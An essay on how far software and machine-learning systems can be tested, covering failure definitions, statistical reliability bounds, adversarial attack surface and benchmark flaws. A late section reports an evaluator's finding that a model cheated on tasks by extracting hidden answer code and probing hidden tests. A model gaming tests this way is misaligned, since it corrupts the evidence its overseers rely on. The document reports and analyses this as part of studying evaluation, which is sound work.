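# How far can large machine-learning systems be tested? Random failure, attack surface and harm to third parties as complexity grows

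## What do failure, testing, attack surface and complexity mean here?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Developers use it to find defects before release, and afterwards cite it as evidence that the product is reliable. Almost every useful program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester sees only a sample of the program's behaviour and has to infer the rest. How well that inference holds up as systems grow is an old question in reliability engineering, the study of how often things break by accident. Machine learning, in which a computer derives a program's behaviour from example data, has given the question a new form. Security researchers ask a related question about deliberate attacks, and lawyers and economists study harm to bystanders. These fields' vocabularies overlap but don't quite match, so this section defines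 the terms.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, all of which are commonly called bugs. Suppose a payroll program contains a line that gives February 28 days in every year. That line is the fault, and the paper calls it dormant until somebody runs the program for February in a leap year. The line then puts a wrong number into the computer's memory, and that wrong internal state is the error. If every employee draws a fixed monthly salary, nothing uses the number and the error has no visible effect. If some employees earn a day rate, a payslip comes out wrong, and this externally visible event is the failure.

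Avižienis and colleagues judge failure primarily by what the system is for, and only secondarily by its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. A program can follow its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. They concede that this makes some failures disputable, since people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. This matters a lot for a system that writes prose or runs errands, because nobody has a complete specification for it.

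### Why a program that never wears out fails as if by chance

Software does not wear out as a bearing does. *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a 2000 survey by Littlewood and Strigini, describes software as pure design, so its failures always come from design mistakes. If a program fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. The "input" here includes timing and whatever else the computer was doing at that moment, which is why engineers often struggle to reproduce a failure. It may therefore seem odd to speak of a program's *probability* of failure.

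A random failure is one that somebody meets in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause it. The randomness comes from the inputs the program receives. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that nobody can predict when an input that triggers a particular fault will next turn up. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system receives in real use its operational profile. If Q(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F is the fixed set of inputs on which the program fails, then the probability that the next input produces a failure is the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

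A program's reliability therefore depends on its setting as well as its code. The payroll program never fails at a firm that pays only monthly salaries and fails every leap year at a firm that pays by the day, though both run identical code. Littlewood adds that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability under one profile from tests run under another.

Faults also differ enormously in how often they appear. Littlewood reprints figures that Adams compiled in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. In each of nine products, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. The most frequent faults, which made up around one per cent of the total or less, each appeared about every 19 months. A tester has almost no chance of finding a 5,000-year fault, but a vendor with 5,000 installations should expect to hear about it roughly once a year.

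An annex to IEC 61508, an international safety standard, turns this reasoning into a simple statistical model. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes the model, which treats each run of the program as a random trial with fixed odds of failure, like a draw from an urn. The fixed odds are a simplification. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives experimental and theoretical evidence that failing inputs can cluster. If they do, and each input resembles the one before, as in a controller that reads a temperature every second, the odds of failure change over time. When inputs drift at random, a failure becomes less likely the longer the program has run since its last one.

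### Programs that nobody wrote

In a conventional program, a person has written each rule, and another person can read it. A neural network, the most common kind of learned system today, turns an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic with stored numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs on example data closer to the desired ones. Engineers write the training algorithm and choose the data, but nobody writes the rule the finished model uses to distinguish a diseased lung from a healthy one.

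Such a model can still contain faults, meaning defects that cause wrong behaviour on some inputs, but no particular line of code is faulty. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, a short guide to reliable machine learning, cite a model that researchers trained on one hospital's chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia. It performed well on that hospital's images but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. As with the payroll code, the operational profile had changed while the model's parameters stayed the same.

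Language models produce text a piece at a time, and most pick each piece partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. The earlier reasoning still holds if the random draw is counted as part of the input, but a tester then has to ask the same question many times.

### Testing, verification and field monitoring

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is some way to decide whether the output is right. An accountant with a calculator can be the oracle for the payroll program. Checking a summary of a legal contract may require a lawyer paid by the hour, and two lawyers may disagree about whether the summary is right.

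The word "verification" has a wide sense and a narrow one. Avižienis and colleagues use it for any check that a system has the required properties, and they count testing as the form that involves running the system. Researchers on neural networks mostly mean a mathematical proof that the system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The narrow sense is more useful for asking what testing can show, because a test gives direct evidence only about the inputs tried, while a proof covers the whole set (and nothing outside it).

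In field monitoring, operators log what the system does after release and look for failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that testing before deployment establishes how the system performs at the start, under stated conditions, while monitoring checks whether that evidence still holds in actual use. Monitoring uses real inputs, drawn from the true operational profile, but the failures it finds have already affected somebody unless a check stopped the action before it took effect.

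How much confidence a run of clean tests can justify is a statistical matter, with its own arithmetic.

### Five things that "complexity" can mean

Littlewood and Strigini note that no universally accepted measure of complexity exists, so they use size as a rough indicator, which for conventional software means lines of code. Their example is the office suite, which gains features with every release. Many of those features serve small groups of users, so faults in them are hard to find and barely worth the vendor's money to fix.

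People usually measure the complexity of a learned model by its number of parameters. A straight line fitted to a scatter of points has two parameters, its slope and its height, while a large language model has billions.

The size of the input space is separate from the size of the system, and it often matters more for testing. A function that adds two whole numbers, each stored in 32 binary digits, fits on one line but accepts 2^64 different pairs of numbers, about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Conversely, a large parameter count does not by itself make a system untestable. A neural network with billions of parameters whose only input is the answers to three yes-or-no questions has eight possible inputs, and a tester can quickly try them all, as long as the network involves no random draw.

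Longer tasks also add complexity. A language model that answers a question about train times produces one reply, which a person can check. An agent, meaning a language model that takes a series of actions through software tools, might book the whole journey by looking up the timetable, picking a train, filling in the form, paying, and filing the receipt. Each action depends on the results of the previous ones, so if the agent misreads the date early on, it pays for a ticket on the wrong day. The tester has to consider sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of possible single replies.

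Finally, systems grow as more components are connected to each other. Ten components have 45 possible pairings and twenty have 190, not counting interactions among three or more. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date repair procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. Testing each component separately would probably have missed the problem.

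A system can grow in one of these ways and stay small in the others, so anyone who argues that large systems can or cannot be tested should say which kind of size they mean.

### Chance and search

The failures discussed so far are ones that people come across by accident. Ordinary use draws inputs according to Q, so an input with almost no probability under Q adds almost nothing to the failure rate. An attacker can ignore Q. He needs only one member of F that he can find and deliver, and he can then send it as often as he likes. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately chosen to make a model fail.

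A fraud against a large British bank shows that a system can work reliably in ordinary use and still be open to attack. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper on computer security by Anderson and Needham, describes how the bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the central computer was busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. Because honest customers do not rewrite their magnetic strips, the bank could have watched millions of ordinary withdrawals without seeing this failure.

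Small systems can be vulnerable too, so the length of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to get right in a hostile setting. Anderson and Needham wrote mainly about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges in which computers prove who they are and agree on secret keys. These protocols have about two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding holes in them years after publication. In 1994, a researcher named Abadi noticed that a three-message protocol from 1982 let the recipient of a message pose as its sender.

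Anderson and Needham contrasted "Satan's computer", where an opponent arranges the worst possible answer at the worst possible moment, with "Murphy's", where things go wrong by chance. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) drew on this contrast in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writing that reliable software has to withstand random errors, while secure software has to withstand an intelligent adversary who keeps trying. Both kinds of failure can start from the same fault. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an attack needs a vulnerability, which is a fault already present inside the system and may be an ordinary programming slip. A thief could exploit one of those 5,000-year IBM faults even if it would do no harm by accident.

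A failure rate counts failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a task. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. It means little unless we know how many tries the attacker was allowed, how much they knew about the system and how much computing power they had. A cleverer attacker can raise the attack success rate even if the system has not changed.

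A system's *attack surface* is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms. A chatbot with a single text box has a small attack surface. Letting it read incoming email enlarges that surface, because anyone who knows the address can then send text to the model. Counting these points, or judging how much each one matters, is harder than defining them.

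### The person outside

Imagine that a bakery rents an agent from a software company to reorder flour. The agent posts a request on a public trade board to find a cheaper supplier, but gets one digit of the bakery's phone number wrong. A supplier replies by email and delivers the flour on time. The wrong number belongs to a retired teacher across town, who gets two hundred calls from millers.

The software company is the developer, the bakery is the operator, and the baker who gives the agent its instructions is the user. The teacher is a third party because she did not build, run or use the system. She agreed to nothing, saw no test results, and has no obvious way to learn where the calls come from. The bakery's records show a completed task, and the agent would pass a test that checked only whether the flour arrived.

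### What a reliability claim has to state

The baker's case depends on what counts as a failure, which reliability engineers insist on settling first. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about an AI system's reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the stated conditions under which the claim is meant to hold) and documented evidence. The claim "The assistant is 99% reliable" includes none of these.

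Their definition of failure covers unacceptable conduct during a task as well as wrong results. An agent that reaches the right answer by reading files it had no permission to open has failed, and one that stops and asks a person when it is unsure has behaved reliably. They also count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. This criterion is difficult to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may be an explanation invented after the fact.

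The envelope specifies the intended users, the expected inputs and the tools the system depends on. It must also specify which hostile conditions, if any, the claim covers. Otherwise, a reader may assume that a figure for random failure also applies to attacks.

Pan and colleagues analyze public-road tests of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They count disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, rather than crashes. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox only 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles against 0.083 for Waymo. These rates don't capture all dangerous behavior, since a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over.

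Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues call for documenting every change to a model, its instructions or its tools and retesting the affected parts, because results from the old configuration may not apply to the new one.

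## What does a test that finds no failure prove?

A passed test proves that the program handled one input acceptably, provided the test oracle judged the output correctly. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". But in the same text he allowed that someone who tries every possible input has proved the program correct, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out.

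Few programs are small enough to test on every possible input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that runs a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, and a billion such machines in parallel would still need about ten trillion years. For two 32-bit numbers, one machine would need 585 years.

### When a few tests are enough

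Since testers can't try everything, they would like a small set of tests that can stand in for all the others. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that such a set can demonstrate the absence of errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra's claim that testing can't do this. Their theorem puts two conditions on the rule for choosing test sets. The program must either pass every set the rule permits or fail every one, and if the program has a fault, at least one permitted set must expose it. If the program passes one permitted set, then by the first condition it would pass them all. No permitted set would then expose a fault, so by the second condition the program has none.

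The proof is easy, but showing that a rule meets the conditions is not. Suppose an engineer has read the code of a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and knows that it computes some straight-line function of its input. Correct answers at two different temperatures then prove it correct at every temperature (ignoring rounding), because only one straight line passes through two points. Without that knowledge, two correct answers prove nothing about a third temperature. Running every path through the code does not prove a program correct either, as Goodenough and Gerhart also showed. A program that doubles a number when it should square it has only one path, and a test of that path with the input 2 passes because both operations give 4.

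Every program has a perfect test set, in the sense that some finite set of tests is certain to expose a fault if there is one. For a faulty program, one input on which it fails is enough, and for a correct program any input will do. But the tester doesn't know which case applies, and William Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can produce such a set for an arbitrary program. Dijkstra argued, in a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that confidence has to come from a program's internal structure, so programmers should write programs whose structure makes them easy to reason about.

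Combinatorial testing is a more modest approach, based on the faults people actually find. D. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and found that one factor or two interacting factors were enough to trigger most of the failures. None of the failures needed more than six. If that holds generally, a tester can cover every combination of values within each small group of factors and ignore combinations that involve more factors. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, but four tests (all off, and each of the three ways to switch on exactly two) include every possible pair of values. The reduction grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover all the pairs.

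This is good evidence about where to look first, but not a guarantee. Failure reports include only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, and people would easily miss a failure that occurs only when eight things coincide. The method also requires the tester to reduce each factor to a few settings, which is easy for a choice of printer but hard for the wording of an email.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

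Statistical testing supports a weaker conclusion but requires no knowledge of the code. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same operational profile. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 will pass 100 tests in a row about 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 tests about 37 per cent of the time, and 3,000 tests about 5 per cent of the time.

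The number of clean tests, n, needed to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p is found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, n is about 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these numbers for the reliability levels in IEC 61508. The same arithmetic gives the number of crash-free miles a self-driving car needs to support a claim about its crash rate.

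Strictly, 95 per cent confidence means only that a program with a failure probability of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Ladkin and Littlewood explain it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. The two readings give almost the same number if every failure probability seemed equally likely before testing, but an assessor who had good reason to expect a bad program should not be 95 per cent sure after 3,000 passes.

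Even on the generous reading, three thousand passes with no failure support only a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses. If customers use the program a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, the tester needs three million tests with no failure.

The bound depends only on p and n, so a clean run of the same length supports the same claim about a program of a thousand lines as about one of ten million. This counts against the argument that size alone makes statistical testing impossible. However, a larger program may well be less likely to have a clean run, and its users may do so many different things that nobody can draw a fair sample of them.

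### What has to be true of the tests

Ladkin and Littlewood complain that developers often just "put in the numbers". In their example, a client wants to run safety-critical software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. Thirty million would be enough to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, less than one failure in ten million hours, if future use followed the same distribution as the logged use. But an operating system carries information over from one moment to the next, so the proper unit of testing is the entire timed sequence of inputs from start-up to shut-down, which is very unlikely ever to occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood say they don't know how anybody could validly show that future use would meet that condition.

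They insist that the distribution of inputs in testing must be *identical* to that in use. Their example is critical software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The developer's logs of ordinary operation don't contain that combination. If the client's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally stop doing its job, even though the two input distributions match everywhere else.

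Many claims don't require the tests to match real use exactly, but the lower the claimed failure probability, the closer the match has to be. If one real input in 10,000 is of a kind that the tests never included, the true failure probability can exceed the tested one by at most one in 10,000. That difference hardly matters for a claim of one failure in 1,000 inputs, but it is too large for the tests to support a claim of one in a million.

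The tester must also notice every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the required number of clean tests doubles. And the environment may contain influences that nobody thought to vary. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the developer of one moderately critical program had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

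### Failure odds of one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. They took a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than 10^−9. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10^10 hours. A tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten copies at once would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years, but they thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even these tests would be too short for a sound estimate of the failure rate, because one observed failure is too little data.

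Developers usually change a program as they test it. They test until something fails, fix it and carry on, and the record of successive failures shows the program getting better. A *reliability growth model* is a formula fitted to this record to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If the trend is steady enough, it might seem possible to predict very high reliability without waiting to observe it.

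Butler and Finelli tried this on data from *Software Reliability*, an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate each fault's failure rate. In program A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and then 0.00077 as the experimenters removed faults one at a time. On a logarithmic scale these points lie roughly on a straight line, and the fitted slope means each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

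A controller that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the mission requirement, its probability of failure per input can be at most 2.78 × 10^−15. According to the fitted line, A1 reaches that level after 23 faults are removed. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, and the expected time to find it is 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs in the experiment, the expected time to find the last such fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

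The line probably also makes the program look more reliable than it is. For the last measurement it gives a failure probability of about 0.00026, a third of the observed value. Over the last four measurements, the observed values fall by a factor of 3.4, while the line falls by a factor of 70. Butler and Finelli assumed a perfect fit even at very low failure probabilities and still reached a hopeless answer, so their argument does not depend on how well the model fits.

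### Why testing pays less and less

Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, which its developers tested and repaired, show the same slowing improvement as A1. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, so it had risen less than fourfold while the running time had risen nearly twelvefold.

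Adams's IBM data help to explain why. Some faults cause failures far more often than others. In the first of the nine products, the most frequent class contained 0.7 per cent of the faults but, by a calculation from Adams's table, caused about 42 per cent of the failures. The rarest class, the 5,000-year faults, contained 34 per cent of the faults and caused less than 1 per cent of the failures. Early testing tends to find the frequent faults, and each repair noticeably reduces failures. The many faults that remain are hard to find, and each causes so few failures that it is barely worth finding individually.

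A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the program's history before the repair contains no information about that fault. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood calls it conservative to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the last repair. Under this rule, a tester whose 2,999th test fails would have to fix the fault and start counting again from zero.

### How the number of faults limits reliability

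Program size does not appear in the zero-failure formula, but it matters if larger programs start out with more faults. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) relates the number of faults to the failure rate after testing. A fault that makes the program fail with probability λ on each input goes unnoticed through T tests with probability (1 − λ)^T, which is close to e^(−λT) for small λ. The fault can cause failures later only if it goes unnoticed, so its expected contribution to the failure probability after T tests is about λe^(−λT).

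This quantity is small when λ is large, because testing will almost certainly have exposed the fault, and when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. It peaks in between, at λ = 1/T, where its derivative with respect to λ is zero. The peak is 1/(eT), with e about 2.718, so no fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its λ. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure probability of at most N/(eT).

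Suppose a program has 100,000 lines and one fault per thousand lines, so N is 100. After a million tests, with every discovered fault repaired, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure in 27,000 inputs. A program ten times as long with the same density of faults has a bound of one in 2,700, and needs ten million tests to reach one in 27,000. On these assumptions, the amount of testing needed for a given bound grows in proportion to the size of the program, which is far slower than the exponential growth in the number of possible inputs.

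Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, that the operational profile stays the same, and that developers detect every failure and correct its cause at once. They argue that temporary violations of these assumptions matter less in the long run. A bad repair, for instance, adds a new fault, but further use tends to expose that fault too. Poor diagnosis has a lasting effect, because if each fault has to cause d failures before developers fix it, the bound becomes d times as large.

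The bound is also pessimistic, because it treats every fault as having the worst possible failure rate. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

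Bishop and Bloomfield's field data mostly fit the bound. One generation of a Brazilian telephone exchange, the Tropico-R, sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound required, though its reliability dipped when engineers installed it at new sites. However, they set N for that comparison at one and a half times the number of faults already known. A developer predicting reliability at release doesn't have that number and must estimate N from something like the number of lines of code.

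*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses a toy program to show how a change of use can weaken the bound. The program has a ten-line opening section that leads to one of two ten-line branches. If 99 per cent of the tests go down one branch and 1 per cent down the other, and real users then split evenly between them, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often in use as it did in testing. Averaged over the whole program, the bound becomes 17 times worse. If the tests split evenly and the users favour one branch 99 to 1, the bound doesn't change. Testing each part in proportion to the amount of code it contains is therefore useful, at least when nobody can predict how people will use the program. Loops, shared subroutines and branches that depend on each other make a perfectly even test impossible for most real programs.

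### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli's enormous durations come from systems that receive many inputs a second. A slow system has fewer chances to fail in ten hours, so each input can have a higher failure probability, and a computer may be able to run the tests much faster than the inputs would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure if each test took a tenth of a second and the requirement were still 10^−9 over ten hours:

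| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They did not think this helped much with the systems they cared about. Nobody can slow a flight controller down to one input an hour, and a system that receives inputs slowly usually spends longer on each one. Checking the answers may take even longer.

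The case is stronger for software that needs no special hardware. A thousand ordinary processors would cut the 31.7 years in the table to about 12 days, as long as each test is independent of the others. Tests are not independent when a fault builds up slowly, as when a program loses a little memory every hour and crashes after a month.

### Where measurement does work

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers give up on measuring reliability too easily. At the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, he and his colleagues built an automated system to test a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. There are about 134 million combinations,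 and testing them all would take under four hours. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs, engineers need 4.61 million tests without a failure, which the same machine could run in about eight minutes.

The oracle, an executable version of the specification, took most of the computing time. Without it, the algorithm could run about a million cases a second on each core, some 3,000 times as fast. So even for a small program with a precise specification, checking the answers took far more computing time than producing them. Ashmore accepts that his approach won't suit all software, and that millions of hours of testing for a real-time system would stretch "the bounds of plausibility". But he argues that a rough number is still useful. If engineers assume that the software practically never fails, they may spend money improving a mechanical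 part when the software is the weaker component.

The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is about 100,000 lines long and has to act when the reactor needs to shut down. Each such occasion is a demand, and the software's reliability is measured as its probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, the designers originally wanted a figure of 10^−4. The licensing evidence included intensive testing, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, and the experts agreed to claim only 10^−3. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case found that 10^−3 was good enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of the kind that supports 10^−4. Supporting that figure at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

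### Adding what was known before the test

Besides test results, developers know who wrote a program, how they wrote it, and whether anyone has analysed the code. Bayesian statistics can combine this background evidence with the tests. The assessor uses the background evidence to estimate how likely each possible failure rate is before testing, then revises those probabilities using the test results.

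Without useful prior knowledge, a test that finds no failure gives little assurance that a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini showed this in 1993 for a system that has run for t0 hours without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the system survives another t hours is t0/(t0 + t). It therefore has a one-in-two chance of surviving another t0 hours and a one-in-eleven chance of surviving another 10t0 hours.

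A prior belief that the program might contain no faults changes this considerably. With conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor states only this partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an engineer gives even odds that the program is perfect and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. Let p be the probability that an imperfect program fails on any one input. After n clean tests, the chance that the next input fails is p(1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n). The worst value of p is about 1.28/n, which makes this chance about 0.28/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance is therefore at most about one in 10,800. The engineer can also claim at least an even chance that the program will never fail under the same profile, which no amount of testing could justify on its own.

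The conclusion now depends on whether the even odds were reasonable. Littlewood doubts that evidence of good working practices can justify such numbers. He found surprisingly little data on how reliable the products of a given development process are, and even good data would describe only the average product. Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection to claims that separately written versions of a program fail independently. At the reliability levels in question, nobody can run the experiment needed to check this.

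DO-178B, a 1992 guideline for aircraft software, prescribes development practices but sets no numerical failure rate for software, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating one. Littlewood objects that this leaves readers to assume that good practice somehow achieves 10^−9 failures per hour. He acknowledges that the service records of then-recent airliners supported their makers' earlier claims, but points out that the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket were no less competent and got it wrong.

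## Why are learned systems harder to test than ordinary programs?

Three thousand tests without an observed failure support a claim about a system's failure rate only if the tester would have noticed a failure and the tests resemble later use. With an ordinary program, an engineer can often meet both conditions. She can also test the parts separately and read the code to see what her tests have missed. All of this is harder with a learned model.

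### Nobody knows the right answer

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people write many programs because they don't know the answers. An engineer who already knew how far a new bridge would sway in a gale would not need a program to calculate it. Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct, or if using the oracle would take too much effort. A tester can still compare such a program with another written independently for the same job, or run it on simple cases with known answers.

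Learned models often have no exact specification to test against, because engineers usually train a model when they can't write the rule down. For example, nobody has an exact specification of what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

*Metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, partly solves the problem. The tester names a relation that should hold between the outputs of several runs, and doesn't need to know the correct output of any of them. Few people know the sine of 37 degrees, but it must equal the sine of 143 degrees, because the two angles add up to 180. If a program gives clearly different answers for the two, it has a fault.

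For a chest X-ray model, the tester might brighten an image very slightly and expect the same diagnosis. If the model reports pneumonia in one version and a healthy lung in the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell without asking a radiologist. But a model that labels both versions healthy passes even if the patient is ill. The test also works only if the change shouldn't affect the correct answer. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare medical condition.

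Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a similar idea to estimate reliability in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They assume that all inputs close enough to a labelled one share its correct label, and estimate how often the classifier gets inputs in that region wrong. They then combine these local results with the operational profile to estimate the probability of misclassifying a random input. This suits a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of labels, but it is much less clear what the "same label" would be for a model that writes a page of advice.

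### Faulty answer keys

Code written by a model looks easier to check, since a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems, each taken from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Solutions are checked with automated tests, including those that accompanied the project's own fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts.

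OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra functionality that the problem didn't describe. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

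The auditors picked problems that were hard for a model, and the 59.4 per cent applies only to those. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, an honest solver could score at most about 84 per cent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the previous six months.

Models sometimes passed flawed tests anyway, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later release of the software had added it. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some of the problems, so each had seen some of the material in training. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks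 scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of those tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

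Some of those passes may be genuine, since a model can guess an unstated requirement, but others may not be. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel review by AI agents under human supervision put this figure at 4.1 per cent. Lax tests, which hide failures, are more dangerous for anyone who relies on the score as evidence of reliability than overly strict tests, which make a model look worse than it is.

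### When the model cheats

A test that checks only the final result will also pass a model that cheated to get it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids (METR, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

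METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally uses the first rule. This rule fits the definition of failure that includes unacceptable conduct along the way. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. All three rules cover only the cheating that somebody detected. METR considers none of the numbers a robust measurement.

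### Parts that cannot be tested alone

Engineers test large conventional programs by dividing them into parts. If one function calculates tax and another prints the payslip, a tester can check each one separately, and a change to the printing code shouldn't alter the tax.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that learned systems lack these boundaries. Training adjusts the weight on each input based on all the others, so changing one input can alter how the model uses the rest. They called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

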